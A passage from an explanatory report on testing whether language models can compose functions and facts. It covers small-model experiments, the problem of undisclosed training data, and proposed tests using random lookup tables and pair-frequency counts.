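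The controlled experiments from 2026 also leave this open, because the language models tested by Cheng and Lippl, and by Pruthi and colleagues, had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Current models also commonly write out intermediate steps, and doing so was enough to let Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers compose. Failures in a single pass, or in an image encoder such as CLIP, are therefore weak evidence that frontier models cannot compose.

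### Testing models with undisclosed training data

Success on ordinary questions is hard to interpret too. Developers of leading models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which combinations are new to a model. As developers add data from the web, the number of examples and the variety of combinations usually increase together, so an improvement from one model to the next could come from either. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks for this reason, and they consider it an open question which real-world training data are sufficient.

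Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can partly work around this by inventing the parts to be combined. They could define three random lookup tables for the 26 letters in a prompt and ask the model to apply them in a given order. There are so many possible tables that the combined one is almost certainly absent from any training set. The researchers should also measure the model's accuracy on each table separately. If it applies each one correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it should get the whole sequence right about 97% of the time. A much lower score would point to a problem with combining the tables.

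A high score would show that the model can compose functions it has just read about. It would not show that the model learned to do so from little data, because its training may have included many exercises of the same form. It also would not show whether the model can combine facts or skills it learned separately in training.

Developers could test this more directly by counting how often each pair of values occurs in their training data, as Uselis and colleagues did for adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, and comparing the model's accuracy on common, rare and absent pairs. Each value would have to be common on its own, so that unfamiliar values did not explain the errors. If accuracy were equally high for all three groups, the model would no longer depend on having seen those particular pairs. It might still depend on the variety of other pairs in training, which developers could test only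 by training more models on less varied pairs.
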